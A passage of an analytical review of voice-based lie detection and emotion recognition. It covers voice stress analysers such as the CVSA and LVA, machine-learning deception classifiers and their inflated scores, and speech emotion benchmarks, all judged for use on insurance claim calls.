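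Lacerda has since repeated the criticism in *A critical phonetic perspective on truth verification by advanced voice analysis technology*, adding that callers' acoustic surroundings are uncontrolled. The argument shows that nobody had a good reason to expect the labels to be right, but not that they are wrong. A formula chosen for no reason could still happen to separate liars from truth-tellers, and only a test can show whether it does.

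Nemesysco and its founder Amir Liberman threatened legal action over Eriksson and Lacerda's article. The journal's web page for the article carries a publisher's note dated 4 December 2008. According to the note, they complained that the article was highly defamatory, contained many inaccuracies and gave them no chance to comment. The article had criticised Liberman's qualifications as well as the software. The publisher accepted that it would have been appropriate to invite a response before publication, agreed to print a letter of objection in a later issue and stopped offering the article online. The note lists no errors in the technical analysis.

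Nemesysco might also reply that its product no longer works as the patent describes. Eriksson and Lacerda expected this, and pointed out that the company still referred to the patent in all its documents and that the functions and thresholds its sellers had discussed with researchers in Florida matched it. However, Liberman obtained another American patent, *Apparatus and methods for detecting emotions in the human voice*, in January 2007, the year their article appeared. Their analysis of the 2003 patent may therefore not cover everything Nemesysco has sold since, and only the company can say how far the program has changed.

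### Laboratory tests

The early tests were mostly mock crimes, in which the researchers assign the roles and so know who is lying. Haddad and colleagues summarise one from 1973, in which Joseph Kubis gave 174 people a part in a simulated theft as thief, lookout or innocent. Polygraph examiners identified the parts with 76% accuracy. Neither of two voice analysis systems could do so. Staff who listened to the sessions could tell the parts apart, but they relied more on their own impressions of the person than on the machine's output.

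Janniro and Cestaro tested the CVSA in 1996 on students, half of whom had committed a mock theft and half of whom knew nothing about it. CVSA examiners ran the tests and scored the charts by the manufacturer's procedures, and about 50% of their decisions were correct. In another mock-crime experiment by Cestaro, 52% were correct. Damphousse and colleagues, who review these experiments, add that sellers of voice stress analysers distrust research from the polygraph field.

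Harry Hollien and James Harnsberger of the University of Florida had no such connection, and they did more to make lying uncomfortable. Their 2006 report, *Voice Stress Analyzer Instrumentation Evaluation*, covered both the CVSA and LVA, and they followed it with journal articles on the CVSA in 2008 and LVA in 2009. They recruited 24 men and 24 women with strong views and recorded them contradicting those views, which the speakers believed their peers would hear or see. The ground truth was the difference between what the speakers believed and what they said. The researchers also used electric shocks to produce stress without lying. The examiners, some of them trained by the manufacturers, did not know which recordings were which.

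Hollien and Harnsberger found that the CVSA was not sensitive to either deception or stress. The share of liars it flagged rose and fell with the share of truthful speakers it flagged. In the 2009 article's tests of LVA, examiners, including two instructors from the LVA firm, flagged between 42% and 56% of the recordings they should have flagged and between 40% and 65% of those they should not have. An insurer cannot tell liars from honest callers with a machine that flags about half of each group.

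### The jail test and its "about 50 percent"

The Oklahoma jail test, by Damphousse and colleagues, covered five drugs. Each seller first trained the interviewers for about a week and approved the questions. The interviewers used the CVSA in the first part of the study and LVA in the second. Answers counted as lies if they contradicted the urine test in either direction, so a man who admitted to using marijuana but tested negative was also counted as lying. Two months after the last interview, the interviewers reviewed the output without knowing the urine results. The sellers' trainers did the same separately.

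The overall sensitivity of 15% and specificity of 91.5% are each an average of five percentages, one per drug, and some of the sensitivity percentages are based on very few lies. The programs detected eight of 45 lies about cocaine, but there were only five lies about opiates, of which they detected one. Across all five drugs combined, the interviewers flagged 17 of 138 lies (12%) and 110 of 1,431 truthful answers (8%).

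The National Institute of Justice's summary compares the programs to flipping a coin and gives their accuracy as about 50 percent, although on average 84.7% of their verdicts were correct. The higher figure means little because 91% of the answers were true, so a program that never flagged anyone would have been right more often.

The 50 percent figure comes from a chart on which Damphousse and colleagues plotted sensitivity against the share of truthful people flagged, following the National Research Council's method for the polygraph. A test that does no better than chance falls on the chart's diagonal, and curves above it mark accuracies of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The point for marijuana fell just above the diagonal, which the researchers read as an accuracy just above 50 percent. This kind of accuracy is close to an AUC.

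They do not give a formula, but it is easy to check the reading. A straight line from one corner of the chart to the average point and another from there to the opposite corner enclose an area equal to half the sum of sensitivity and specificity:

(0.15 + 0.915) ÷ 2 = 0.53

If the scores follow bell curves instead, the same point gives an AUC of 0.59. Damphousse and colleagues read the chart fairly loosely. For the men who had used cocaine, they read a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 89% as about 70% accuracy, but the straight-line method gives 55% and the bell-curve method 61%. An AUC between 0.5 and 0.6 would be a fair summary of the whole test, about the same as the last section calculated for pitch or vocal tension alone.

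The average hides a difference between the programs. The table below adds up the results for the five drugs. I have not used the jail study's summary tables because they contain errors. They show 16 lies caught with the CVSA and 45 false alarms by LVA's trainers, but the drug-by-drug results give 7 and 61.

| Program | Who read the output | Lies flagged | Truthful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
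| CVSA | Interviewers | 7 of 72 (10%) | 78 of 763 (10%) |
| CVSA | Seller's examiner | 7 of 36 (19%) | 102 of 379 (27%) |
| LVA | Interviewers | 10 of 66 (15%) | 32 of 668 (5%) |
| LVA | Seller's examiners | 3 of 68 (4%) | 61 of 672 (9%) |

The CVSA did no better than chance, whoever read it. LVA did better when the interviewers used it, since they flagged lies three times as often as truthful answers. Luck would rarely produce a gap that large among 734 independent answers, but these were not independent because each man gave several, and ten lies is a small number to rely on. Still, this is the study's most favourable result for LVA and deserves an explanation.

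The last row of the table makes it unlikely that the software was responsible. LVA's own trainers, working from the same interviews, flagged truthful answers more often than lies. If the output had contained a clear signal, the trainers should have found it. Damphousse and colleagues also measured how well the two groups agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They had hoped for at least 0.80, but the correlation ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 for LVA, depending on the drug, and from 0.16 to 0.52 for the CVSA.

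The interviewers may have picked up cues by ear. An LVA user has to listen to the recording and cut it into segments before the software can analyse it fully, so they probably heard each man's answers a second time. They did not know the urine results, but they could still have noticed a hesitant "no".

### Listening without the machine

A 2013 study of police questioning by Frank Horvath and colleagues compared LVA with unaided listening, using recordings of 31 truthful and 43 deceptive people. Two LVA operators averaged 48% correct decisions on the truthful people and 25% on the deceptive ones. Three interviewers who listened to the same recordings without the software averaged 68% on the truthful people and 71% on the deceptive ones.

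Horvath and colleagues suggest that the successes users report with LVA may come from the operator's judgement. The result fits the Kubis experiment, in which the staff did better than the machines, and it may explain the interviewers' results in the jail. The listeners also did much better than the 54% accuracy people usually achieve in experiments, perhaps because they were experienced interviewers or because police questioning gives a listener more to judge from. There were only three listeners, so it would be unwise to expect the same from call centre staff.

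### The favourable results

Damphousse and colleagues found only two papers suggesting that voice analysis could detect deception, and neither had been peer reviewed. One was an unpublished manuscript, and the other was a 2005 conference paper in which Hopkins and colleagues tested five programs on recordings from 56 criminal cases. They reported an average accuracy of about 68%, somewhat higher with experienced users. How good that result is depends on how many of the suspects were lying. If two-thirds were, an examiner who called everyone a liar would have scored 67%.

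Haddad and colleagues also obtained a perfect score when they ran 48 utterances from the polygraph examinations of two murder suspects through the Lantern and the Vericator. Both systems indicated stress in every utterance where it was expected according to the ground truth. But both suspects later confessed, so the test included no innocent suspect, who might have sounded just as stressed. In addition, the ground truth came partly from the polygraph examiner. The official abstract of the 2002 edition of their report concludes that the two systems recognise stress, but that their ability to detect deception "was not proven".

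Police officers who used the systems gave mixed accounts. One reported a success rate of about 97% when he compared his tests with confessions. Another said that several people who had failed all the relevant questions turned out not to have committed the crime. Eriksson and Lacerda point out that a success rate based only on confessions leaves such people out.

### Objections from the sellers

The sellers' main objection is that people in experiments have nothing to lose, so there is no stress for the machine to detect. This is reasonable for a mock theft by students, but less convincing for the Florida experiments and even less so for the jail study, in which 46% of the men who tested positive for cocaine had denied using it. However, the interviewers had promised that nothing the men said would be used against them, and Damphousse and colleagues accept that the men would have had more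 to lose in a police interview.

Some evidence comes from people with more to lose. Palmatier (2000) used recordings from polygraph examinations of 50 suspects whom investigators had confirmed as deceptive and 50 whom they had confirmed as truthful. CVSA examiners could not tell the two groups apart. James Meyerhoff and colleagues interviewed American soldiers and compared their CVSA results with their blood pressure and two stress hormones. The CVSA results were unrelated to all three. This is evidence against the claim that the CVSA detects stress, which is separate from the question of whether it detects lying.

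The objection also creates a problem for insurers that use the machine. If it works only when the speaker faces serious consequences, it is a poor choice for their routine calls, because a policyholder who exaggerates the value of a stolen bicycle has far less at stake than a man under arrest.

The other common complaint is that the testers used the equipment wrongly. The CVSA did have a real problem in the jail: the microphone recorded nothing if it was too far from the man's mouth, and the signal overloaded if it was too close. The seller's examiner found about half of the charts unreadable, so the examiner's row in the table rests on fewer answers, though the readable half gave no sign that the CVSA worked. The microphone problem also raises doubts about how the system would cope with a caller holding a phone in a kitchen.

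Before the interviews began, the researchers sent their plan to their LVA trainer, Thomas Winscher. They would have preferred yes-or-no questions, but the LVA staff insisted on answers in full sentences. Winscher approved the plan and wrote, "It should work!" After the data were in, David Watson, chief operating officer of the distributor V, objected that the questions came too quickly, full sentences were unnatural, there were no control questions, and the men knew they would not be held to account. He recommended doing the study again.

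Some of these objections may be right. Rapid questions about five drugs could well blur any reaction to one of them. But an objection raised after the results are known deserves much less weight than one raised before, particularly when the seller's own trainer had approved the method. Damphousse and colleagues took the objections seriously and recommended further tests, but said Watson's requirements made LVA almost impossible to test with their approach. They later learned that the company had designed another product, Gate Keeper, for short yes-or-no answers.

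### Could the raw measures still be useful?

Aaron Elkins and colleagues recorded people lying and telling the truth in interviews and analysed the recordings with LVA software (*Vocal Analysis Software for Security Screening*, 2012). The software's overall verdict was no better than chance. But when they analysed its individual measures separately, a few differed between lies and truthful answers, including the average plateau length.

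Both results can be true. The measures depend on how smooth or hissy the wave is, so if lying slightly alters the voice, it may slightly alter the measures too. Liberman's formula could then combine them so badly that the difference disappears, in which case a better formula might preserve it.

Anyone who tests enough measures will find some that differ between liars and truth-tellers by chance. Nemesysco has claimed that LVA extracts more than 120 "emotional parameters" from each piece of speech. Even if lying affected none of them, testing each at the usual 5% level would find about six that appear to distinguish the two groups (120 × 0.05 = 6). A new formula built from those six would work quite well on the recordings used to choose them and fail on the next set of callers.

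Combining measures makes this worse. If a researcher has recordings of 30 people and takes 29 measures of each, some weighted sum of the measures will almost always separate the liars from the truth-tellers perfectly, even if a coin toss decided who went into which group. This happens because 29 adjustable weights are enough to fit chance differences among 30 people.

The usual safeguard is to fix the whole formula, including the threshold, and then test it on people whose data were not used to build it. Elkins and colleagues' result is a good reason to run such a test, but it is not evidence that a revised LVA would pass. A company that changes its formula after an unfavourable study needs to test the new version in the same way each time.

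The most recent of these tests dates from 2013, so a seller could fairly say that none of them included its current software. Testing that software would not be hard, because Damphousse and colleagues offered other researchers their audio clips and a record of which answers were lies, so that they could try other devices on them. A seller who thinks a newer version works could start by having someone independent run it on those clips.

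## Machine-learning models trained to detect lies in speech

Eriksson and Lacerda found no justification for the thresholds in LVA's formula. A machine-learning model gets its formula from examples instead. Researchers collect recordings of people lying and telling the truth, and a program searches for the combination of sounds that best separates the two. The search might find a pattern that Liberman missed, or one that has nothing to do with lying.

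### How a lie classifier is built

1. Label the recordings. Somebody marks each one true or false, and the model learns to reproduce those marks. If the marks come from juries, it learns to predict juries.
2. Turn the sound into numbers. One way is to choose the measurements by hand. The toolkit openSMILE tracks pitch, loudness, jitter and other properties through a recording and summarises each track by its average, its range and so on, which gives 6,373 numbers in one standard set. The newer way is to use an embedding, a long list of numbers produced by a neural network that has already trained on speech in general. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, trained such a network on up to 60,000 hours of unlabelled speech. They sorted short stretches of sound into clusters, hid parts of each recording and had the network predict which clusters the hidden parts belonged to.
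3. Fit a classifier, which gives weight to the numbers that best separate the two sets of marks. As with the 29 measures of 30 people in the last section, it can always fit the recordings it learned from, so its score on those means nothing.
4. Test it on speakers whose voices played no part in the first three steps, because an insurer's callers will be strangers to the model.

The last step matters more with embeddings than with a handful of chosen measurements. An embedding is less likely to miss useful information about the voice, but it also contains information that can identify the speaker. *A Fine-tuned Wav2vec 2.0/HuBERT Benchmark For Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021) applies the same pretrained networks to emotion recognition and to speaker verification, which means checking whether two recordings come from the same person.

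### Four sets of recorded lies

The first cleanly recorded corpus, or research collection, of deceptive speech came from Columbia University, SRI International and the University of Colorado. Hirschberg, Benus and colleagues described it in *Distinguishing Deceptive from Non-Deceptive Speech* (2005). They gave 32 Americans tests in six areas and said they were looking for people who matched a profile of top entrepreneurs. They rigged the tests so that everyone missed the profile in four areas, and offered a chance at a $100 prize to anyone who could persuade an interviewer that their scores did match. The speakers pressed one of two hidden pedals to mark each answer as true or as containing something false. The interviews produced about seven hours of speech.

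Hirschberg and colleagues' model classified 61.5% of sentences correctly using only the sound, while always answering "true" would have been right for 60.2%. The score rose to 66.4% when they added the words and some facts about each speaker, and they concluded that people differ in how they lie. That may be true, but the facts included the speaker's identity and how often that speaker said "um" when lying and when telling the truth. To use those rates, an insurer would already have to know which of a caller's statements were lies.

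People did no better with these interviews. In *Human Detection of Deceptive Speech*, Enos, Benus and colleagues (2006) had 32 listeners judge statements, 63.9% of which were true. The listeners were right 58.2% of the time. Enos and colleagues were encouraged that machines had beaten both chance and human listeners. The comparison is a little unfair to the listeners, because a program can learn from its training data that most of the statements are true. Someone who said "true" at random four times out of five would also have scored about 58%.

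A second corpus was used in a research competition at the 2016 Interspeech conference. Schuller, Steidl and colleagues (2016) describe it in *The INTERSPEECH 2016 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge*. Students at the University of Arizona either "stole" an exam key from a departmental computer or collected a harmless leaflet. An animated computer character then interviewed them, and the thieves had to lie about the theft. The recordings contain 162 minutes of speech from 72 people. The organisers scored entries by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for guessing however rare the lies are. Their own model scored 68.3% from sound alone. Levitan, An and colleagues (2016), in *Combining Acoustic-Prosodic, Lexical, and Phonotactic Features for Automatic Deception Detection*, reached 69.4% by adding words and pronunciation patterns.

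Participants in both experiments had little at stake, unlike the speakers in the courtroom corpus that Verónica Pérez-Rosas and colleagues published in 2015. It contains 121 video clips, averaging 28 seconds, of 56 defendants and witnesses in trials and on crime programmes. The clips are labelled according to how each case ended, and 61 are labelled as lies. *Deception Detection in Videos* (2017) reports an AUC of 0.877 on these clips for a combination of face, voice and words, with voice the best single source. The score was impressive for its time and did much to make learned lie detection look feasible.

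The largest of the four is Columbia's cross-cultural corpus, in which 340 native speakers of American English or Mandarin, all speaking English, played a lying game in pairs. Each wrote down 24 facts about their life and then lied about a random half of them to a partner behind a curtain. *Acoustic-Prosodic Indicators of Deception and Trust in Interview Dialogues* (Levitan, Maredia and Hirschberg, 2018) describes a model trained on the sound of these answers. The model was right about 75% of the time, compared with 57% for the partners and 50% for chance.

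None of the four consists of telephone calls.

### What the words contribute and what the sound contributes

An insurer already has the claimant's words from the claim form, so a voice product is worth buying only if it adds information to them. The table compares models given only the audio with models given only a transcript of the same recordings.

| Recordings | Source | Chance | Sound only | Words only |
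|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia-SRI-Colorado interviews | Hirschberg and colleagues | 60.2% | 61.5% | 61.0% |
| Interspeech mock theft | Levitan and colleagues | 50% | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| Courtroom clips | Miah and colleagues | 50% | 68.0% | 69.4% |
| Miami University laboratory clips | Miah and colleagues | 50% | 62.2% | 65.9% |

The last two rows give results from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) for the better of its two simple neural networks that handled both kinds of input. In the Miami clips, 80 people described someone they liked and someone they disliked, once truthfully and once not.

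Models trained on words and models trained on sound score about the same, and combining the two helps little. The combination scored 62.8% in the Columbia-SRI-Colorado interviews, and in the mock theft it scored about one point higher than sound alone. *Deception Detection in Videos* found that transcripts were the weakest source in the courtroom clips and attributed this to its word vectors, the lists of numbers that represented the words. Miah and colleagues trained a newer language model on the transcripts alone, and it scored 76% on the same clips.

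Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled 3,653 models that detect lies from words and found an average accuracy of 74.4%. Embeddings and large language models had brought no improvement, and the researchers suspect a ceiling of 70–75% under current research practices. The evidence behind the average is weak, and much of it concerns fake online reviews. Only 12% of the research reports used verifiable lies, and only 24% of the models were tested on data from a different source than their training data.

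### How scores become too high

The simplest way to inflate a model's score is to include the same speakers in both the training and test data. Suppose each person in a corpus appears in two clips and either lies in both or tells the truth in both. A researcher splits the clips at random into four parts, trains on three and tests on the fourth. Consider a model that recognizes voices perfectly but cannot detect lies. For three in four test clips, the training data includes the speaker's other clip and its label, so the model labels them all correctly. It labels the rest at random and gets half of them right, for a total of 87.5%.

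Real corpora are less extreme, and some of the courtroom speakers both lie and tell the truth. Still, Miah and colleagues describe their four parts as balanced between lies and truths but don't mention keeping speakers separate. That may not be easy, because papers disagree on how many speakers there are. *Unsupervised Audio-Visual Subspace Alignment for High-Stakes Deception Detection* (2021) counts 47 in a usable subset of 108 courtroom clips. *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also keeps 108 clips but counts 58 speakers, more than the 56 usually given for all 121.

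The cross-cultural corpus is safer from this problem because everyone in it lied about half the time, so recognising a voice does not reveal the answer. A model could still have learned each person's habits, because Levitan and colleagues divided the data by answer, with 80% for training and 20% for the test, so the same speaker could appear in both. Another reason for caution about the 75% accuracy is that when they compared eight common voice measures one by one, only maximum pitch and maximum loudness differed reliably between lies and truths. The difference in pitch works out at about d = 0.10, whereas 75% accuracy requires d = 1.35, or about 170 independent cues of that strength. The model had 384 measures, but many of them overlap. It may have found combinations that the one-by-one comparisons missed, and a test on new speakers would show whether it did.

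The mock theft has a different flaw. Everyone, thief or not, first answered ten background questions truthfully, so every lie in the corpus comes from the later questions about the theft. A model can therefore score well by identifying which question the speaker is answering. If the innocent students gave as many answers about the theft as the thieves did (432), then 691 of the 1,123 truthful answers were background answers. A model that labelled every answer about the theft a lie would catch all the lies and correctly label 62% of the truthful answers. Its balanced accuracy would be 81%, higher than any score reported above for this corpus, even though it could not distinguish lies from truthful answers about the theft.

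Some entries probably did exploit this. The system in *Prosodic Cues and Answer Type Detection for the Deception Sub-Challenge* (Montacié and Caraty, 2016) used pauses and the type of answer, such as the denial of an offence, and beat the organisers' score by 3.8% on the test data. Levitan and colleagues found that truthful answers contained more dates and numbers, and took this as support for the finding that liars give fewer details. It could equally mean that background questions tend to ask for dates and numbers.

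Labels taken from verdicts can be wrong because juries make mistakes. A defendant who denies the charge and is convicted is labelled a liar, even if innocent. Some of the courtroom clips come from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Even a correct verdict doesn't show whether every sentence in a 28-second clip is true. Random labelling errors usually lower a model's score, and Loconte and colleagues found that text models did about five points worse with labels inferred from sources such as court decisions than with verifiable ones. Systematic errors can raise the score. If juries tend to disbelieve hesitant witnesses, those witnesses will more often be labelled as lying, and a model that learns the same bias will look accurate.

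A model can also classify recordings correctly by using cues unrelated to lying. *Can lies be faked?* (2022) reports that Mambreyan and colleagues found a gender bias in the courtroom set that a classifier can exploit, and men's and women's voices are easy to tell apart. The clips also come from several kinds of source. If the exonerated people mostly spoke in one sort of room and the convicted in another, a model could learn to separate the two groups by the rooms' echo.

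Finally, 121 clips is a small sample. Random guessing would score between 41% and 59% on them 19 times out of 20. If 20 teams each tried a different method that was no better than chance, the best would typically score about 58%, and that result would be the most likely to be published.

### Asking an audio-language model

Large audio-language models take a recording and a written question and reply in words, so a user can ask whether the speaker is lying. They need no training on lies, which removes the problem of repeated speakers. Miah and colleagues tested one called MERaLiON-AudioLLM this way. It judged 67% of the courtroom clips and 49% of the Miami clips correctly. Its other reported score on the Miami clips, which accounts for both kinds of error, is almost exactly what a model would get by giving every clip the same verdict.

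They also had a second audio model, Qwen2-Audio, describe each speaker's tone, pitch and signs of stress, and gave the descriptions to language models along with the transcript. The descriptions sometimes helped slightly but often did not.

The audio-language model may have reached 67% from the words alone, because a recording contains the words as well as the voice. Its score should therefore be compared with one from transcripts of the same clips. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, classified about 80% of the courtroom transcripts correctly after being given a few labelled examples. Some of that accuracy may come from memorised text, because the clips include famous cases such as the trial of Jodi Arias, and language models are trained on text that covers such trials. On the Miami clips, in which unknown students talk about people they know, GPT-4o scored only 56%.

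These models are several generations old, and newer ones would certainly process the words better. To test whether they also get more information from the voice, a researcher could have actors or a speech synthesiser read the same transcripts aloud in a neutral tone. Any drop in accuracy compared with the original recordings would be the voice's contribution.

### Training on one corpus and testing on another

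There are good reasons to think learned models could succeed where the CVSA and LVA failed. Fixed formulas rest on someone's guess about how lying changes the voice, and training a model on data can show that the guess was wrong. A learned model can also combine many cues that are individually too weak to use, and it can take account of timing, which seems to be a better sign of lying than pitch. Pretrained networks are trained on far more speech than any human examiner has heard, which gives them a detailed representation of ordinary talk.

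A model that has learned what lying sounds like should recognise lies in recordings that other researchers made for other purposes. In the most encouraging result, from 2016, Levitan and colleagues trained one model on short answers from Columbia's cross-cultural lying game and tested it on the mock theft. Using sound alone, it reached a balanced accuracy of 59.8%, compared with 60.7% for a model trained on the mock theft itself. Models using words did not transfer, and their accuracy fell to between 47% and 50%.

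This is evidence that something in the voice transfers, though it may not be a sign of lying. In the mock theft, as in the councils' calls, neutral questions came before worrying ones, and every lie was an answer to a worrying question. A model that detected only tension would therefore beat chance on this test.

In 2024, Guo and colleagues ran a broader test using the courtroom clips, the Miami clips, a laboratory set called Bag of Lies and, for testing only, an American television game. When trained and tested on the same corpus, the best-known kind of audio network they used scored 76% on the courtroom clips but only 56% on each of the two laboratory sets (Miami and Bag of Lies), in which the same people told both truths and lies. When they trained it on one corpus and tested it on another, it averaged 53.4% over nine pairings. A pretrained network that worked directly from the sound wave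 averaged 53.6%.

Under the usual bell-curve assumption, 53.6% accuracy corresponds to d = 0.18, slightly less than the d of 0.21 that DePaulo and colleagues found for pitch. On unfamiliar recordings, then, a neural network with millions of adjustable weights detected lies about as well as measuring pitch alone would.

Guo and colleagues did better than this average when they trained the pretrained network on both laboratory sets together. It scored between 64% and 69% on the courtroom clips, depending on the order in which they fed it the data. Chance would rarely produce such scores with 108 clips, though they tried many combinations and this was among the best. The result fits the idea that real stakes make lies easier to hear. But the same networks scored between 43% and 58% on the television game, and training on the courtroom clips plus one laboratory set gave between 51% and 56% on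 the other laboratory set.

Researchers in the field accept that this is the main problem. *SVC 2025* (2025), the first competition built around it, reports that earlier work had mostly tuned models within one setting. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe the second competition in *SVC 2026*. Eighteen teams trained on four public corpora, and the winner was right 71% of the time. Its system turned measurements of facial muscles and estimated emotions into written descriptions for a language model to interpret, so it depended heavily on the face, which a telephone call doesn't show. The next two teams scored 57–58%, but almost entirely by calling clips truthful. The scores that Zhu and colleagues give imply that the second team caught between 4% and 7% of the lies.

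Models that detect lies in text have the same difficulty. In *UNIDECOR*, Velutharambath and Klinger (2023) combined English corpora of reviews, court testimony, opinions and strategy games, and found it hard to make a model trained on one kind of text work on another.

A seller could answer that an insurer needs a lie detector only for its own claims line, and that it has thousands of recorded calls to train one on. This is a fair point, and it makes models' failures on corpora they weren't trained on less damaging than they look. But the evidence conflicts on how well models do with the kind of speech they were trained on. They scored 56% on the two laboratory sets and 75% on the much larger cross-cultural corpus, where some of the test answers may have come from people who were also in the training data. The insurer would also need to know which of its past callers had lied. It usually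 knows only which claims its investigators rejected, and a model trained on those decisions would learn to predict what investigators decide, as a model trained on verdicts learns to predict what juries decide.

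## Machine-learning models that infer emotion or stress from speech

An insurer that does not know which of its past callers lied has no labels for training a lie detector. Emotion labels are much easier to get, because researchers can play clips to people and ask how the speaker sounds. Speech emotion recognition uses labels collected this way, and its datasets are far larger than those for lies. A model trained on these labels predicts how listeners would describe a voice, so "angry" on an officer's screen means that people would probably call the voice angry.

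### What the labels record

In most older collections, actors read fixed sentences in a range of emotions, and the label is the emotion the actor was told to portray. RAVDESS, a standard example described in *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), has eight emotions, from calm to disgusted. Newer collections use recordings of people who were not acting. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 35 collections, 28 of them acted and seven drawn from sources such as podcasts and television. All seven natural collections are labelled with the emotion that listeners perceived, and neither this label nor the emotion an actor was told to portray records what the speaker felt.

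The largest natural collection in English is MSP-Podcast, which Busso, Lotfian and colleagues built over ten years and describe in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (2025). They cut 6,007 podcasts into clips of 2.75 to 11 seconds and threw out any with music, much background noise or a second voice. Most ordinary speech is neutral, so they used existing emotion models to find clips likely to be emotional. At least five people then rated each clip. They chose one main emotion out of eight (anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt and neutral) or wrote in another. They also scored the clip from 1 to 7 for valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to active) and dominance (weak to strong). The emotion with the most votes became the clip's label, and the average rating became its score on each scale. The corpus has 267,905 clips.

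Arousal on this scale is how active the voice sounds to a stranger, which need not match how fast the speaker's heart is beating.

### How often listeners agree

Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two raters agree on half the clips and would agree on a fifth by chance, kappa is (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.375. For the main emotion in MSP-Podcast, kappa is 0.411. No emotion won the vote in 48,180 clips (18%), even after the team had removed 430 unreliable raters and had their clips rated again.

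Raters agree less on ordinary talk. For one test set, the team rated every usable clip from 117 podcasts without first searching for emotional ones, and kappa was 0.294. In *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026), votes were spread widely across the categories for 33.5% of the clips in this set, compared with 20.4% of the training clips.

People agree much better on a few broad categories. In *Human-Guided Reasoning with Large Language Models for Vietnamese Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), three raters sorted speech into angry, calm and panicked with a kappa of 0.857. Busso and colleagues reasonably consider 0.411 high for eight emotion categories in natural speech, but the disagreement still limits what any score can mean.

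Zhang and colleagues give the example of a clip that one of five raters calls neutral, two call angry and two call sad. Because angry and sad tie, MSP-Podcast would label the clip "no agreement", and the corpus's balanced test set excludes such clips. Suppose the five votes exactly reflect how people in general hear the clip, and five new listeners rate it. Their most common label would be angry 32% of the time, sad 32% and neutral 6%, and the top labels would tie 31% of the time. Even a model that perfectly captured how people hear this clip could do no better than answer "angry" or "sad", and that answer would match the new panel's label only 46% of the time when the panel produced one.

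If 90% of people heard anger in the clip, the same perfect model would match the panel 99% of the time. A low benchmark score can therefore reflect ambiguous voices as well as a weak model. The officer sees only one emotion label on the screen, which most listeners might not have chosen.

### From a recording to a score

*MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), which won the emotion category task in a competition at the 2025 Interspeech conference, is a good example of current practice. Pretrained speech encoders such as HuBERT and WavLM turn a recording into an embedding. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and a text encoder turns the transcript into a second embedding. Another network combines the two embeddings. A small final layer, the prediction head, turns the result into a probability for each of the eight emotions and an estimate of arousal, valence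 and dominance.

The team trained 14 such models, most of them on both sound and words, and added a layer that learned how much weight to give each one. They trained on the full set of votes, so a clip with two votes for happy and one for neutral counted as two-thirds happy. This let them use about 20,000 clips that had no winning emotion. When they used only the winning label, the score fell by 8% of its value, more than for any other change they tried.

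That score was macro-F1, the usual measure for emotion categories. Suppose a test contains 100 angry clips, and the model labels 80 clips angry, 40 of them correctly. It finds 40% of the angry clips (its recall), and 50% of its "angry" labels are correct (its precision). F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.44. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 across all the categories, so fear counts as much as neutral even if fear clips are far rarer.

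For the scales, researchers use the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between the model's scores and the listeners', the σs are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, and the μs are their averages. A model that always scores clips exactly one point higher than the listeners do has a correlation of 1, but if both standard deviations are 1, its CCC is only 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67.

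### Scores on natural speech

The Interspeech 2025 challenge on recognising emotion in naturalistic speech drew 93 research teams. The winning entry, *MEDUSA*, was right about 43% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of each emotion, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Its macro-F1 was 0.432, compared with 0.329 for the organisers' baseline. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) highlights systems that combined audio with text. A March 2026 thesis, *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language*, raised the best macro-F1 on the same test to 0.440.

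Models score better on the valence, arousal and dominance scales. Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues won the competition's other task, and their paper, *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025), notes that no team in the previous year's contest had exceeded an average CCC of 0.533. Busso and colleagues' later audio-only baseline reached 0.63 for both valence and arousal and 0.48 for dominance on the balanced test.

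A balanced test doesn't resemble a claims line, where most callers probably sound neutral most of the time. On the unselected podcasts, the same baseline's macro-F1 fell from 0.356 to 0.206, and it labelled 28% of the clips correctly. Neutral clips made up 58% of those with one of the eight labels, so labelling every clip neutral would have been correct about twice as often. That approach would never detect anger, and Busso and colleagues deliberately trained their model to give more weight to rare emotions. As a result, it assigned emotions to many voices that listeners found neutral.

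In the most recent comparison, *Audio System One Model*, Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2026) ran a range of systems on 3,113 podcast clips. They retrained one of *MEDUSA*'s component models, which scored 0.400. Their own system, which answers written questions about a voice, scored 0.383 from sound alone, and an earlier version that also received a transcript scored 0.402.

The researchers also tested six audio-language models without emotion training, and the best scored 0.311. Given only the transcript, that model still scored 0.261, or 84% as much, so it was relying mostly on the words. On 17 collections in which the words gave no clue to the emotion, the best audio-language model scored 0.281 and the researchers' own system scored 0.419. All six were open models with fewer than nine billion parameters, so the largest commercial systems may detect more from the voice.

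### Older scores, and other speakers and lines

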